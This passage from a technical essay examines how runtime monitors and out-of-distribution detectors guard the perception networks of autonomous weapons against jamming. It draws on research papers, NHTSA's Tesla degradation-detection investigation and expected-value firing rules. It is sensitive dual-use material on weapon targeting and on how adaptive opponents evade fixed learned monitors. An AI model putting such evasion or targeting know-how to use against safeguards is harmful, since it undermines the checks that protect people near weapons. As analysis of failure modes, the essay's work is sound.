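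Designers can combine frames instead. If the detector accepts 20% of jammed frames and the frames are independent, the chance that ten in a row all pass is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about once in ten million cases. A rule could sound the alarm when at least five frames in a block of ten look abnormal. With independent frames, this rule would catch 99.4% of jammed blocks and give one false alarm about every 87 minutes. Voting would seem to have turned a mediocre detector into an excellent one in a third of a second.

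Successive frames are not independent, however, because the same jammer affects all ten at nearly the same angle and strength. If its signal produces an acceptable score in the first frame, it will probably do so in the next nine. Suppose the detector flags every frame for 80% of jamming signals and no frame for the other 20%. It still accepts 20% of jammed frames on average, but the chance that all ten pass is also 20%, whereas it would be one in ten million if frames were independent. Real cases should fall between these extremes, and a designer who doesn't know how strongly the frames are correlated can't rely on a figure much below 20%. Correlation also makes the estimate for false alarms unreliable, because low sun can make every frame look abnormal for a minute.

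Kahya and colleagues tested their detector on 22,458 frames of strangers, but the frames came from only eleven people. An acceptance rate of 19.5% could mean that the detector occasionally accepts each of them, or that it accepts two of them almost every time. Voting over frames would correct the first kind of error but not the second. In a jamming test, the number of separate jamming conditions therefore matters more than the number of frames, and the test's designer should report the acceptance rate for each condition.

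### Rejecting images that the network can still classify

Benchmarks for OOD detection mostly use unseen classes, such as photographs of frogs for a network trained only on cats and dogs. Any answer is then wrong, so rejecting the input never discards a correct one. But a jammed or foggy image of a truck still shows a truck, and the network may well classify it correctly.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should therefore detect the network's errors and not unfamiliar inputs. They define the scope of a network $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct, where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer:

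$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

The ideal monitor accepts exactly the inputs in this set. An OOD detector instead draws its boundary around the training distribution, which is a different set.

Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference with small photographs whose brightness they increased step by step. The network's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It isn't obvious at which step the images stop being "in distribution". Suppose a perfect OOD detector accepts 1,000 original images and rejects 1,000 brightened ones. The published accuracies then imply the following:

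| Brightness factor | Network's errors in all 2,000 images | Errors the detector catches | Correct answers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 259 | 196 (76%) | 804 |
| 3 | 511 | 448 (88%) | 552 |
| 4 | 684 | 621 (91%) | 379 |

The detector misses 63 errors in every row because the network makes them on ordinary images, which a perfect out-of-distribution detector must accept. At the mildest setting, about four in five of the answers the detector rejects are correct.

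The same pattern appeared across their experiments, which combined two network designs with 27 sets of outliers. Nine sets contained new classes, nine contained images with changed brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and nine contained adversarial inputs. A simulated perfect OOD detector caught fewer than 93% of the network's errors in most of the tests with new classes, and often a smaller share in the others. In the notation for a weapon's perception, $P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{wrong})$ stayed above 7% in most cases, even though the detector identified every outlier correctly. Six real detectors also ranked differently on catching errors than on detecting outliers, so the winner of an OOD benchmark may not be the best monitor.

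Later work has adopted this position. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) grades monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different criterion, rejecting an input if the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its output normally relies. This could catch a runway position that the network computed from something other than a runway, though a good forgery would contain the right features.

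The argument is convincing about how to grade monitors but less decisive about when a weapon should fire. To measure how well a monitor catches errors, a designer needs labelled errors, and nobody has these for a jammer that hasn't appeared yet. An OOD alarm can still support the more modest conclusion that no test result covers the input. Civil aviation treats an unavailable RAIM check as sufficient reason to break off an approach, and an unfamiliar image could likewise be sufficient reason for a weapon to break off an attack. The last column of the table shows the drawback, and whether it is acceptable depends on how the harm from a wrong strike compares with the harm from a missed one.

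In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard trained a monitor to separate a network's correct answers from its errors on corrupted images, unseen classes, adversarial inputs and ordinary images. The monitor was a linear classifier that used the network's last features and its sorted class probabilities. They left out corrupted images that the network classified correctly, because they didn't want the monitor to reject them. The AUROC was 0.973, 0.957 and 0.941 on three image sets of increasing difficulty.

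These results are strong, but the evaluation has two limitations. The training and test images had the same 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and compression, so the figures don't show how the monitor would respond to a new kind. The test also left out corrupted images with correct answers, so it doesn't measure how many of them the monitor would needlessly reject.

### What learning theory rules out

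Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm can learn to detect outliers from normal data alone. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), states the requirement as follows. A domain $D$ is one combination of normal data and outliers. The risk $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of a detector $h$, which counts both mistakes on normal inputs and outliers that it accepts. An algorithm $\mathbf{A}$ receives $n$ normal examples $S$, and it succeeds if

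$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[R_D(\mathbf{A}(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\Bigr] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every domain in a chosen collection. With enough data, the detector must come arbitrarily close to the best one available, whatever the outliers turn out to be.

They prove that this is impossible if the collection includes domains in which outliers overlap with normal data. Suppose, for example, that normal inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one domain, the outliers lie between 2 and 3, so the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1. In another, half of all inputs are outliers and they lie between 0.8 and 1, where they are five times as common as normal inputs, so the best detector rejects that range. The training data are the same in both domains, so no algorithm can determine which detector to build, and more data won't help.

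Jamming produces this kind of overlap. A weakly jammed radar image can look just like one from a noisy day, and a deceptive echo is an outlier deliberately placed among the normal data. The theorems formally concern new classes, so applying them to degraded images of known classes is an analogy. The reasoning about identical training data still applies.

Fang and colleagues find that detection is not always learnable, even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap. For fully connected networks, it is learnable in this setting only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital camera images meet this condition, but even an 8-bit greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has $256^{1024}$ possible values, a number with 2,467 digits, so finiteness alone gives little practical assurance that detection can be learned.

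Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under some realistic conditions, for example when the outliers differ clearly from normal images in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, and that different situations need different detectors. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply that existing theory is too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which in learning theory generally means that the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. This improves the theory but would help a weapon designer less, because the designer would still have to know how much data is enough for a jammer that nobody has recorded.

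### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's confidence measures doubt about which known class is right, and a feature distance measures whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network can learn to tell cats from trucks and aircraft without learning features that separate cats from dogs. In their test, the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

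They estimated how much of the problem any feature-based detector could fix. For each of several networks trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier with access to both normal and outlier features. Where even the oracle confused the two, the features had lost the difference between them, at least in a form a linear classifier could use. On the hardest outliers, the oracle's error rate stayed above 5% for the largest model, which had trained on images from across the internet.

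The features often held more information than the detectors used. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed the outliers themselves to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set of outliers worsened detection of other sets. Ensemble disagreement has a related flaw. It shrinks as normal training data accumulate, even if unfamiliar inputs remain just as likely.

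Scores based on the network's output also did poorly. On average across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images also accepted over 60% of outliers (the FPR95). On photographs of striped surfaces, these scores were close to chance. This fits the suspicion that regular patterns are harder to detect than plain noise, although the test used photographs rather than jammed sensor input.

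*Decodable but Not Detectable (2026)* finds that one widely used benchmark had put a class from the training data among the outliers. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some of the failures in this field come from flaws in the tests. But the paper doesn't dispute the main criticism, and it describes its findings as reinforcing those of Li and colleagues.

Li and colleagues' criticism is weaker for jamming in one respect, because most of their evidence comes from new classes. *The Effect of Covariate Shift and Network Training on Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mariani, Klomp and colleagues, 2023) finds that detectors respond mainly to changes in image features and largely ignore whether the class is new. Mariani and colleagues shrank the same photographs with different resizing methods, some of which add visible noise. The Mahalanobis distance detected the noisier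 versions much more easily, while softmax confidence changed less. They treat this as a fault in the benchmarks, because the detector was picking up the noise and not the new content, but a detector in a weapon should pick up noise. A feature distance such as this may therefore be better suited to noise jamming than its record on new classes suggests.

This advantage conflicts with the practice of training networks to ignore noise and fog. Li and colleagues point out that such a network's output can't also reliably indicate noise or fog. They saw this conflict when they trained a small image network with outlier exposure. Detection of new classes mostly improved, but accuracy on degraded or otherwise altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%. A designer could avoid some of this trade-off by giving the detector its own network, which doesn't have to ignore noise, or by monitoring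 the sensor hardware.

### Jamming that was not in the training data

Recordings of known jammers are the obvious outliers to train a detector on, and it should then reject those jammers and close variants. How much other jamming it rejects depends on what it has learned to recognise.

Li and colleagues trained a network on images of keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class, "anything else", whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but it failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It had learned to use the third class for things similar to cups or skyscrapers.

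A detector trained on noise jamming could fail in the same way. It may learn to recognize jammed frames by their raised, even background, and then accept interference that adds a few sharp echoes without changing the background. Those echoes look more like targets than noise. Gorbett and Blanchard report a similar problem with outlier exposure, where normal images with added noise made poor training outliers and realistic photographs from other sources worked better.

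Training a detector on more jammers helps, but a good average result on recordings of those same jammers is weak evidence that it will detect a new one. Designers can test this by omitting one family of jamming at a time from training and then testing the detector on it. If the detector accepts 2% of jammed frames from the families it trained on and 60% from the omitted one, 60% is the better estimate for a new jammer. Even that may be too low, because the designers know every family in the test.

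### When the opponent adapts

A false-positive rate is an average over a fixed set of outliers. Weather doesn't change in response to a detector, so the average is a useful guide to errors in bad weather if the set is representative. An opponent, however, can choose which outliers the detector receives. Suppose there are 20 equally harmful kinds of jamming, and a detector rejects all frames from 19 of them and none from the last. In a test that uses each kind equally often, the detector accepts only 5% of jammed frames. But if the opponent learns which kind gets through and uses only that one, the detector accepts all of them.

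A fixed threshold makes the detector easier to evade. The designer has to set it before the weapon is used, and every copy then has the same blind spots. The opponent can observe which attacks succeed and reuse them, and would learn much more from a captured weapon. Updating the detector closes a gap only after someone has noticed it, and failures that raise no alarm are hard to notice.

Conventional alarms also have fixed thresholds, but evading them can make jamming less effective. A jammer that stays below a limit on received power has to transmit less, so the signal it is trying to hide is easier to recover. With a learned score, a disturbance that is harder to detect isn't necessarily less harmful. Gorbett and Blanchard expect that an attack aimed at the features their monitor uses would probably defeat it, and they cite an existing attack of this kind against another detector. Such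 attacks need access to the network, which an opponent in the field may lack. Even so, a rejection rate measured on previously recorded jamming can't be used as a bound on what an adapting opponent could achieve.

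## Can something outside the network raise the alarm?

Uncertainty scores and out-of-distribution detectors mostly work from the same input as the network, often after normalisation has removed the signal's absolute level. An outside monitor can use measurements that the network never receives, such as how much the receiver has reduced its amplifier gain. Many of these measurements need little computing, and engineers can often set the thresholds without examples of jamming. But they only measure the condition of the input, so the monitor can miss errors that the network makes on good input.

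### Gain, saturation and spectrum

A receiver's analogue-to-digital converter handles a limited range of signal strengths, so an automatic gain control turns the amplifier down when the input gets stronger. If a noise jammer raises the input power by 20 dB, the gain falls by about 20 dB and the digital samples look much the same as before. The jamming is then hard to find in the samples but obvious in the gain setting, so a monitor can compare the gain with its normal value and set a jamming flag if the gain falls too far.

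The gain control takes time to react, and a very strong jammer can exceed its range. The converter then clips, recording its maximum value for every stronger sample. If it normally clips at three standard deviations of Gaussian noise, it clips about 0.27% of samples. Jamming that quadruples the power doubles the standard deviation, which raises the share to about 13%. The equivalent for a camera is the share of pixels at maximum brightness, which reveals a laser or low sun but not fog.

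Power measurements miss weak interference, though weak noise also does little harm. Suppose a satellite signal has the typical carrier-to-noise density of 45 dB-Hz and the receiver's bandwidth is 2 MHz. The signal is then 18 dB weaker than the noise in that band. A noise jammer 10 dB stronger than the signal raises the total power by only 0.6 dB, which a monitor could easily miss, but it lowers the carrier-to-noise density by the same amount. A jammer 50 dB stronger than the signal raises the noise by 32 dB. The gain monitor should easily detect that change, and the carrier-to-noise density falls to 13 dB-Hz, well below the 25 dB-Hz lock threshold.

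Spoofing can do harm without adding much power. Eight counterfeit signals, each as strong as the real one it imitates, would raise the total power by about half a decibel, a change that a warming amplifier could also cause.

A spectrum measurement splits the power by frequency, so it can reveal a narrow tone that barely changes the total. It is less useful against wideband noise, which raises the power at every frequency equally. *Real-time Pre-Correlation GNSS Interference Classification with Lightweight Learned Algorithms* (Soner, Aksoy and Halaçlı, 2026) compares recordings of a quiet band and a band filled with wideband noise, which looked the same except in total energy. The researchers divide their spectral features by the energy to remove the effect of signal power, but also keep the energy as a separate input. Without that input, the division would remove the difference between the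 two recordings. All three researchers work for companies that sell navigation or anti-jamming technology, though the similarity between the recordings follows from basic signal theory.

### Image quality, second sensors and motion

Fog reduces contrast without adding much electrical noise, so a camera needs a check on the image itself. In the standard model of uniform fog, an object's contrast with its background falls exponentially with distance $d$:

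$$C(d) = C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast in clear air and $\beta$ describes how dense the fog is. With $\beta = 0.01$ per metre, a truck that is 60 grey levels brighter than the road stands out by 22 levels at 100 metres and by 3 at 300 metres. A monitor can measure contrast and sharpness in the region around each detection. Measuring the whole frame is less reliable, because nearby objects stay clear and raise the average. The check raises false alarms over snow or calm water, which have little contrast even on a clear day, and it misses a decoy, which can look sharp.

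A second sensor helps if the same cause is unlikely to disable both. Suppose a camera places a vehicle at a bearing of 10.0 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a radar places it at 11.5 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the squared difference divided by its expected variance is

$$d^2 = \frac{(11.5 - 10.0)^2}{0.2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 7.8$$

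Two correct measurements of the same vehicle would give a value above 6.63 only 1% of the time, so the monitor flags a conflict. It can't identify which sensor is wrong, just as RAIM with five satellites can't identify the faulty one. A missing detection is harder to interpret. If the camera reports a launcher and the radar reports nothing, the camera may be wrong or the radar may be jammed, so the comparison needs a validity flag from each sensor.

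Comparing two sensors misses errors that both share. An inflatable launcher with metal reflectors could fool both a camera and a radar. If two sensors use the same satellite-navigation position to place their detections on a map, an error in that position will put both detections in the same wrong place.

Another check is whether a detection moves and changes plausibly from frame to frame. A truck can't jump 500 metres in a second, and it should look larger as a drone approaches. An object 600 metres away appears a third larger after the drone has flown 150 metres towards it. If the detection stays exactly the same size and in the same place in the frame, the cause may be dirt on the lens. The check also catches labels that flicker between frames. It misses a tractor that the network consistently labels a launcher, because a launcher could plausibly move the same way, and it misses deception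 that slowly pulls a track away from the real target.

### A noise estimate beside a learned radar detector

Suppose a learned detector receives normalised radar echoes and reports that there are no aircraft in the area. A conventional circuit beside it averages the power in 400 range cells before normalisation and compares the average $\hat{\mu}$ with the level of a quiet receiver, $\mu_q$:

$$\Delta = 10\log_{10}\frac{\hat{\mu}}{\mu_q}$$

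In a quiet receiver with independent cells, this average fluctuates by only about 5%, so chance would almost never raise $\Delta$ by even 1 dB. If the radar can detect a certain aircraft at a range $R_0$ in quiet conditions, the fourth-power law for echoes gives its range under noise jamming as about

$$R(\Delta) = R_0 \times 10^{-\Delta/40}$$

The decision logic can now receive a range along with the answer. Suppose $R_0$ is 100 kilometres and the weapon may fire only if there are no aircraft within 50 kilometres:

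| Rise in noise | Network's answer | Range at which the answer holds | Validity flag for the 50-kilometre check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | No aircraft | 100 km | Valid |
| 6 dB | No aircraft | 71 km | Valid |
| 20 dB | No aircraft | 32 km | Invalid |

The network gives the same answer in every row, and its confidence could also be the same. The flag switches to invalid when the noise has risen by about 12 dB. This threshold follows from the mission's requirement and the radar equation, without using any recordings of a jammer.

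The range formula describes a conventional detector, and a network may lose sensitivity sooner. Designers should measure how far away the network can detect aircraft at several noise levels and use those measurements instead. The measurements are valid only for the kind of noise tested. The flag is also poor at detecting false echoes, because two of them, each with a hundred times the noise power, raise the average power across 400 cells by less than 2 dB.

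### Networks with a constant false-alarm rate

Normalising a network's input removes the noise power, so a fixed threshold on the network's scores gives the same rate of false alarms in weak and strong noise. This partly reproduces the behaviour of a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector.

This covers the power of the noise but not its character. The network's scores on spiky sea clutter may follow a different distribution from its scores on ordinary noise. Diskin, Beer and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with CFARnet, a way of training detectors to keep their false-alarm rate constant across different noise conditions. In simplified form, the training loss is

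$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{detection}} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} D(P_i, P_j)$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of the network's scores on target-free data under noise condition $i$, and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. The second term penalises a network whose scores on empty data shift with the conditions. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the false-alarm rate steadier but can cost accuracy. They also prove that the best detector under this constraint approaches a standard classical test, which first estimates the unknown noise parameters from the data.

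For a weapon, this would replace an unknown false-alarm rate with a designed one. The training keeps this rate constant only across the noise conditions it included, so a new kind of interference could still change the rate. Like conventional CFAR, CFARnet can also miss aircraft under jamming while its false-alarm rate stays steady, so it still needs the noise estimate alongside it.

### Learned classifiers of jamming

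Many researchers now train networks to recognise interference with satellite navigation. Zeng, Shu and colleagues (2026) say in *JSR-GFNet* that simple power measurements detect strong jamming well but often fail to identify its type. A receiver needs the type to choose a countermeasure, such as a notch filter that removes a single tone. An abort rule depends mostly on whether there is harmful interference at all, so for strong jamming a power threshold may be enough without a network.

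A learned classifier could help more when interference is weak or structured, but those cases are difficult for it too. Zeng, Shu and colleagues report that networks trained on spectrograms, images of signal power by time and frequency, perform much worse as the jamming weakens. These spectrograms also discard the signal's phase, which makes some communication-like jamming look the same as plain noise. The researchers' own network uses the raw samples as well as spectrograms, though they trained and tested it on simulated signals.

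Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany, with a co-author from the arms manufacturer Diehl Defence, recorded real transmissions. Heublein, Feigl and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization*, placed an antenna at one end of a large hall and a signal generator at the other, with absorber walls between them in some recordings. A network had to distinguish six types of interference from a clean signal. They tested it once on interference with the same bandwidths as in training and once on interference with other bandwidths:

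| Task | Same bandwidths as in training | Different bandwidths |
|---|---|---|
| Type of interference | 99.88% correct | 96.15% correct |
| Power of the interference | 86.42% correct | 55.96% correct |

Accuracy was still 96%, but the error rate rose from 0.12% to 3.85%, about 32 times as many errors. The change in conditions was mild, because the signals still came from the same generator in the same hall. The power estimates worsened more, which matters if the decision logic uses them to judge how badly the jamming has degraded the receiver.

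The accuracy figures don't show how often the network would raise a false alarm. Only 576 of the dataset's 42,592 recordings (about 1.4%) were free of interference. If the test had the same mix, a network could mistake every clean signal for jamming and still reach 96.15% accuracy. On many missions, a weapon would receive clean signals for much of its flight, so its designers would need the false-alarm rate separately.

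*Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (Heublein, Raichur and colleagues, 2025) moved from the hall to two German highways and the Austrian Alps. It lists reasons why a classifier may fail at a new site: new jamming devices, different antennas, different distances, changing satellite positions, and reflections from trees and buildings. The researchers describe how hard it was to combine datasets that differed in these ways. They also write that the practical performance of such methods "remains unclear", partly because jamming is illegal, which makes realistic recordings hard to obtain.

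A learned monitor can therefore make the same kind of error as the network it watches. It may classify an unfamiliar jammer as "no interference" with high confidence, and the weapon would then have confident but wrong outputs from both the network and the monitor. Suppose the network fails on 10% of degraded inputs and the monitor also misses 10% of them. Both fail on 1% of degraded inputs if their failures are independent, but on 10% if they fail on the same inputs, in which case the monitor catches none of the network's failures. They are more likely to fail together when they share a sensor, a normalisation step or training data.

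### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

A US road-safety investigation concerns a monitor of this kind in millions of cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes under a driver's supervision and relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well enough.

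The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026 the agency closed that evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine incidents, including the one fatal crash. NHTSA's closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes investigators had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility, failed to alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions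 with missing or late alerts. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the monitor and the perception system failed in the same crashes.

The new analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In its opening document, NHTSA also raises concerns about the updated monitor. Tesla began developing the update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal November 2023 crash to the agency. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

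NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, asks for the training data, classification thresholds and error counts of two versions of the monitor, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which implies that the monitor is itself a trained classifier. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and which visibility conditions the system can't recognise at all. It also asks about changes that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the monitor to miss more real cases.

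The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the question about false detections, after the company asked for more time to compile documents. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as under way. It also reported a new crash into a police car at a closed freeway in California. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part, so the crash can't yet count as evidence about the monitor.

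The agency has not concluded that the cars have a defect. Its letter calls the failure to detect degradation and warn the driver an "alleged defect", which the engineering analysis is meant to investigate. The agency found the late and missing alerts by reviewing crashes it chose because something went wrong, so they don't show how often the monitor works. The error counts it requested could help show that. The agency also believes the count of nine may be too low, because Tesla said gaps in its data prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

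Tesla's side of the case is mostly confidential. NHTSA reports that Tesla's own analysis found the updated monitor might have affected three of the nine incidents, which suggests it would not have affected the other six. In April 2025 the company said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation from glare. Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the upgraded investigation. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire reply, so no public version exists. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's investigation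 page were redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended removing radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR". The argument has some merit, because a poor second sensor adds false detections and conflicts that the software has to resolve. But it concerns average performance, and a cross-check is most valuable in the rare conditions when the main sensor fails. Tesla also gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which investigators consider particularly relevant, but its contents aren't public and the title alone proves little.

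False alarms are a problem on the road too. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that, on the day NHTSA sent its letter, the agency closed a separate evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. No public evidence links that braking to the degradation monitor. Still, a manufacturer that receives complaints about needless braking has a reason to make its monitors less sensitive, much as a commander would if a weapon kept aborting sound missions.

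Two lessons from the case also apply to weapons. First, a monitor that depends on the same cameras as the perception system can miss the conditions that blind it, even ordinary ones such as glare and dust. Second, an alarm has to come early enough to be useful. A car at 30 metres per second that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop, or about 109 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. An alert one second before impact leaves only 30 metres. A weapon's alarm has to come while the weapon can still break off its attack.

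Other parts of the Tesla case apply less well to autonomous weapons. Nobody was trying to defeat Tesla's monitor, so the case can't show how such a monitor would perform against a jammer. FSD also hands control to a driver, who may see through glare better than the camera does, while an autonomous weapon may have no such backup.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a way to use a complex component that nobody can fully verify. The system combines the complex controller with a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches from one to the other. Engineers verify only the backup and the monitor. If the monitor switches in time and the backup works, the system stays safe whatever the complex controller does. The Simplex architecture is an early version of this design.

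The design works well for limits on movement. Suppose a network flies a small quadcopter that must not leave a permitted area. The backup brakes to a hover. With speed $v$, braking deceleration $a$, a switching delay $\tau$ and distance $d$ to the boundary, the monitor has to switch when

$$d - e \leq v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $e$ is a bound on the error in the measured position. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the right side is 50 metres. If the position could be wrong by 15 metres, the monitor has to switch 65 metres from the boundary. An engineer can verify this rule without knowing anything about the network.

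The switch needs a condition that a simple monitor can measure, and such a monitor can't measure whether the network has misidentified the target. That depends on the target's true identity, and if a simple monitor could determine that, the weapon wouldn't need the network. This is the central difficulty of applying runtime assurance to perception.

Designers have to use indirect signs of error: a raised noise floor, poor contrast around the target, a conflict between two sensors, or, more slowly, an error rate estimated over a batch of answers by a technique such as the optimal-transport method. A rule could forbid firing whenever the radar's noise floor is more than 12 dB above its quiet level. Engineers can verify that the monitor always enforces this rule, but not that the network is right about the target whenever the noise floor is low.

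Even measurable conditions can be checked reliably only if the measurements are accurate. A spoofed receiver can report that the quadcopter is well inside its permitted area, with a small error bound, while the aircraft is crossing the boundary. The monitor then works as verified and doesn't switch to the backup. The backup may also need the same sensor. A hover that relies on satellite navigation will drift with a false position, and a return flight could end in the wrong place.

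## What should a weapon do when its perception may be wrong?

Even if a monitor detects degraded input in time, designers have to decide what the weapon should do next. Runtime assurance relies on a simple backup known to be safe, but a weapon does not always have one.

A fail-safe weapon moves to its least harmful state after a detected failure, while a fail-operational weapon keeps doing its job, perhaps less accurately, because it has a second way to do it. A lift can be fail-safe because it can stop, but an airliner that loses an engine has to be fail-operational because it has no harmless way to stop in mid-air.

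### Candidate safe states

| State | What the weapon does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold arming | Flies on and lands without exploding | The impact can kill, and an unexploded warhead stays behind |
| Abort | Breaks off the attack, then circles or flies home | It needs fuel and working navigation |
| Divert | Steers to a place chosen in advance as empty | It has to know its own position, and the place may no longer be empty |
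| Self-neutralise | Disables or destroys itself | Debris or blast can hit people below |
| Hold fire | Stays in the launcher | The target may attack first |
| Return control | Leaves the decision to a person | It needs a working link and enough time |

A weapon's options depend on its type and its stage of flight. An artillery shell can't circle, and a drone in its final dive may be too low to divert. Jamming that cuts the control link usually makes it impossible to return control to a person. Even with a working link, the person may be of little help. Human control depends on the interface, the operator's training and the time available, not just on having an abort button, according to UN research cited in Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons.

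### When is firing worth the risk?

Let $p$ be the true probability that the weapon has the right target, $b$ the benefit of a right engagement and $c$ the cost of a wrong one. If holding fire costs nothing, firing is justified when its expected value is positive:

$$p\,b - (1-p)\,c > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 99, the threshold is 99%. Suppose the system reports 99% under jamming but is right only 60% of the time. By its own figure, firing is exactly at break-even, and a report of 99.1% would pass the test. The true expected value is

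$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 99 = -39$$

A few such engagements can outweigh many good ones. If the weapon is right 99.9% of the time on clean input, each clean engagement is worth 0.90 on average. The weapon then does more harm than good overall if undetected jamming affects more than about 2.3% of engagements. A jamming flag that can't identify targets but stops 90% of the jammed engagements, with no false alarms, raises that threshold to about 19%.

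The rule changes when holding fire is also dangerous. Let $m$ be the cost of not firing at a real target. Firing is then better than holding if

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c+m}$$

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives and explodes. Over a town, it can usually break off at little cost, because the launcher it was looking for may still be there in an hour. So $m$ is close to zero and the threshold stays near 99%. (If the launcher is about to fire, $m$ is higher.)

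A ship's last defence against missiles is a gun or short-range interceptor. A missile that appears 9 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second, arrives in 30 seconds. If a hit on the ship counts as −200 on the same scale, the probability threshold for firing falls to 33%. At a true probability of 60%, firing has an expected value of −39 and holding has one of −120, so the ship should fire on evidence too weak to justify an attack by the munition over the town.

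But if the other possibility is an airliner, and shooting it down counts as a loss of 1,000, the threshold for firing rises to 83% and the ship should hold fire at 60%. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to make a similar choice, between the risk of being hit and the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft.

Engineers can't measure how bad each error would be, because that is a moral and political judgement, and the law doesn't simply let a commander trade wrong strikes against right ones. The calculation is still useful because it separates how bad each error would be, which depends on where the weapon is and what it protects, from how often the network is right under the present conditions. A single confidence threshold mixes the two together, and when the network's sensors are jammed, its reported confidence may be a poor guide to how often it is right.

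### Guided shells and bombs without a valid fix

Designers of satellite-guided munitions have dealt with lost signals for decades, and they have chosen different responses. Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, has two of them. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, described both in 2004, in DOT&E's *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*:

- If jamming prevents the shell from acquiring GPS at all, it follows a ballistic path like an ordinary shell and does not detonate on impact. The firing solution places the end of this path at a point designated "safe to discard".
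- If the jammers are near the target, the Army expects the shell to continue on inertial navigation and hit the target.

Excalibur is therefore fail-safe if it never gets a fix and fail-operational if it loses the fix late. Continuing after a late loss was acceptable because the resulting error had a limit. The Army required the first jam-resistant version to have a circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the shells land, of 30 metres under jamming and 20 metres without it.

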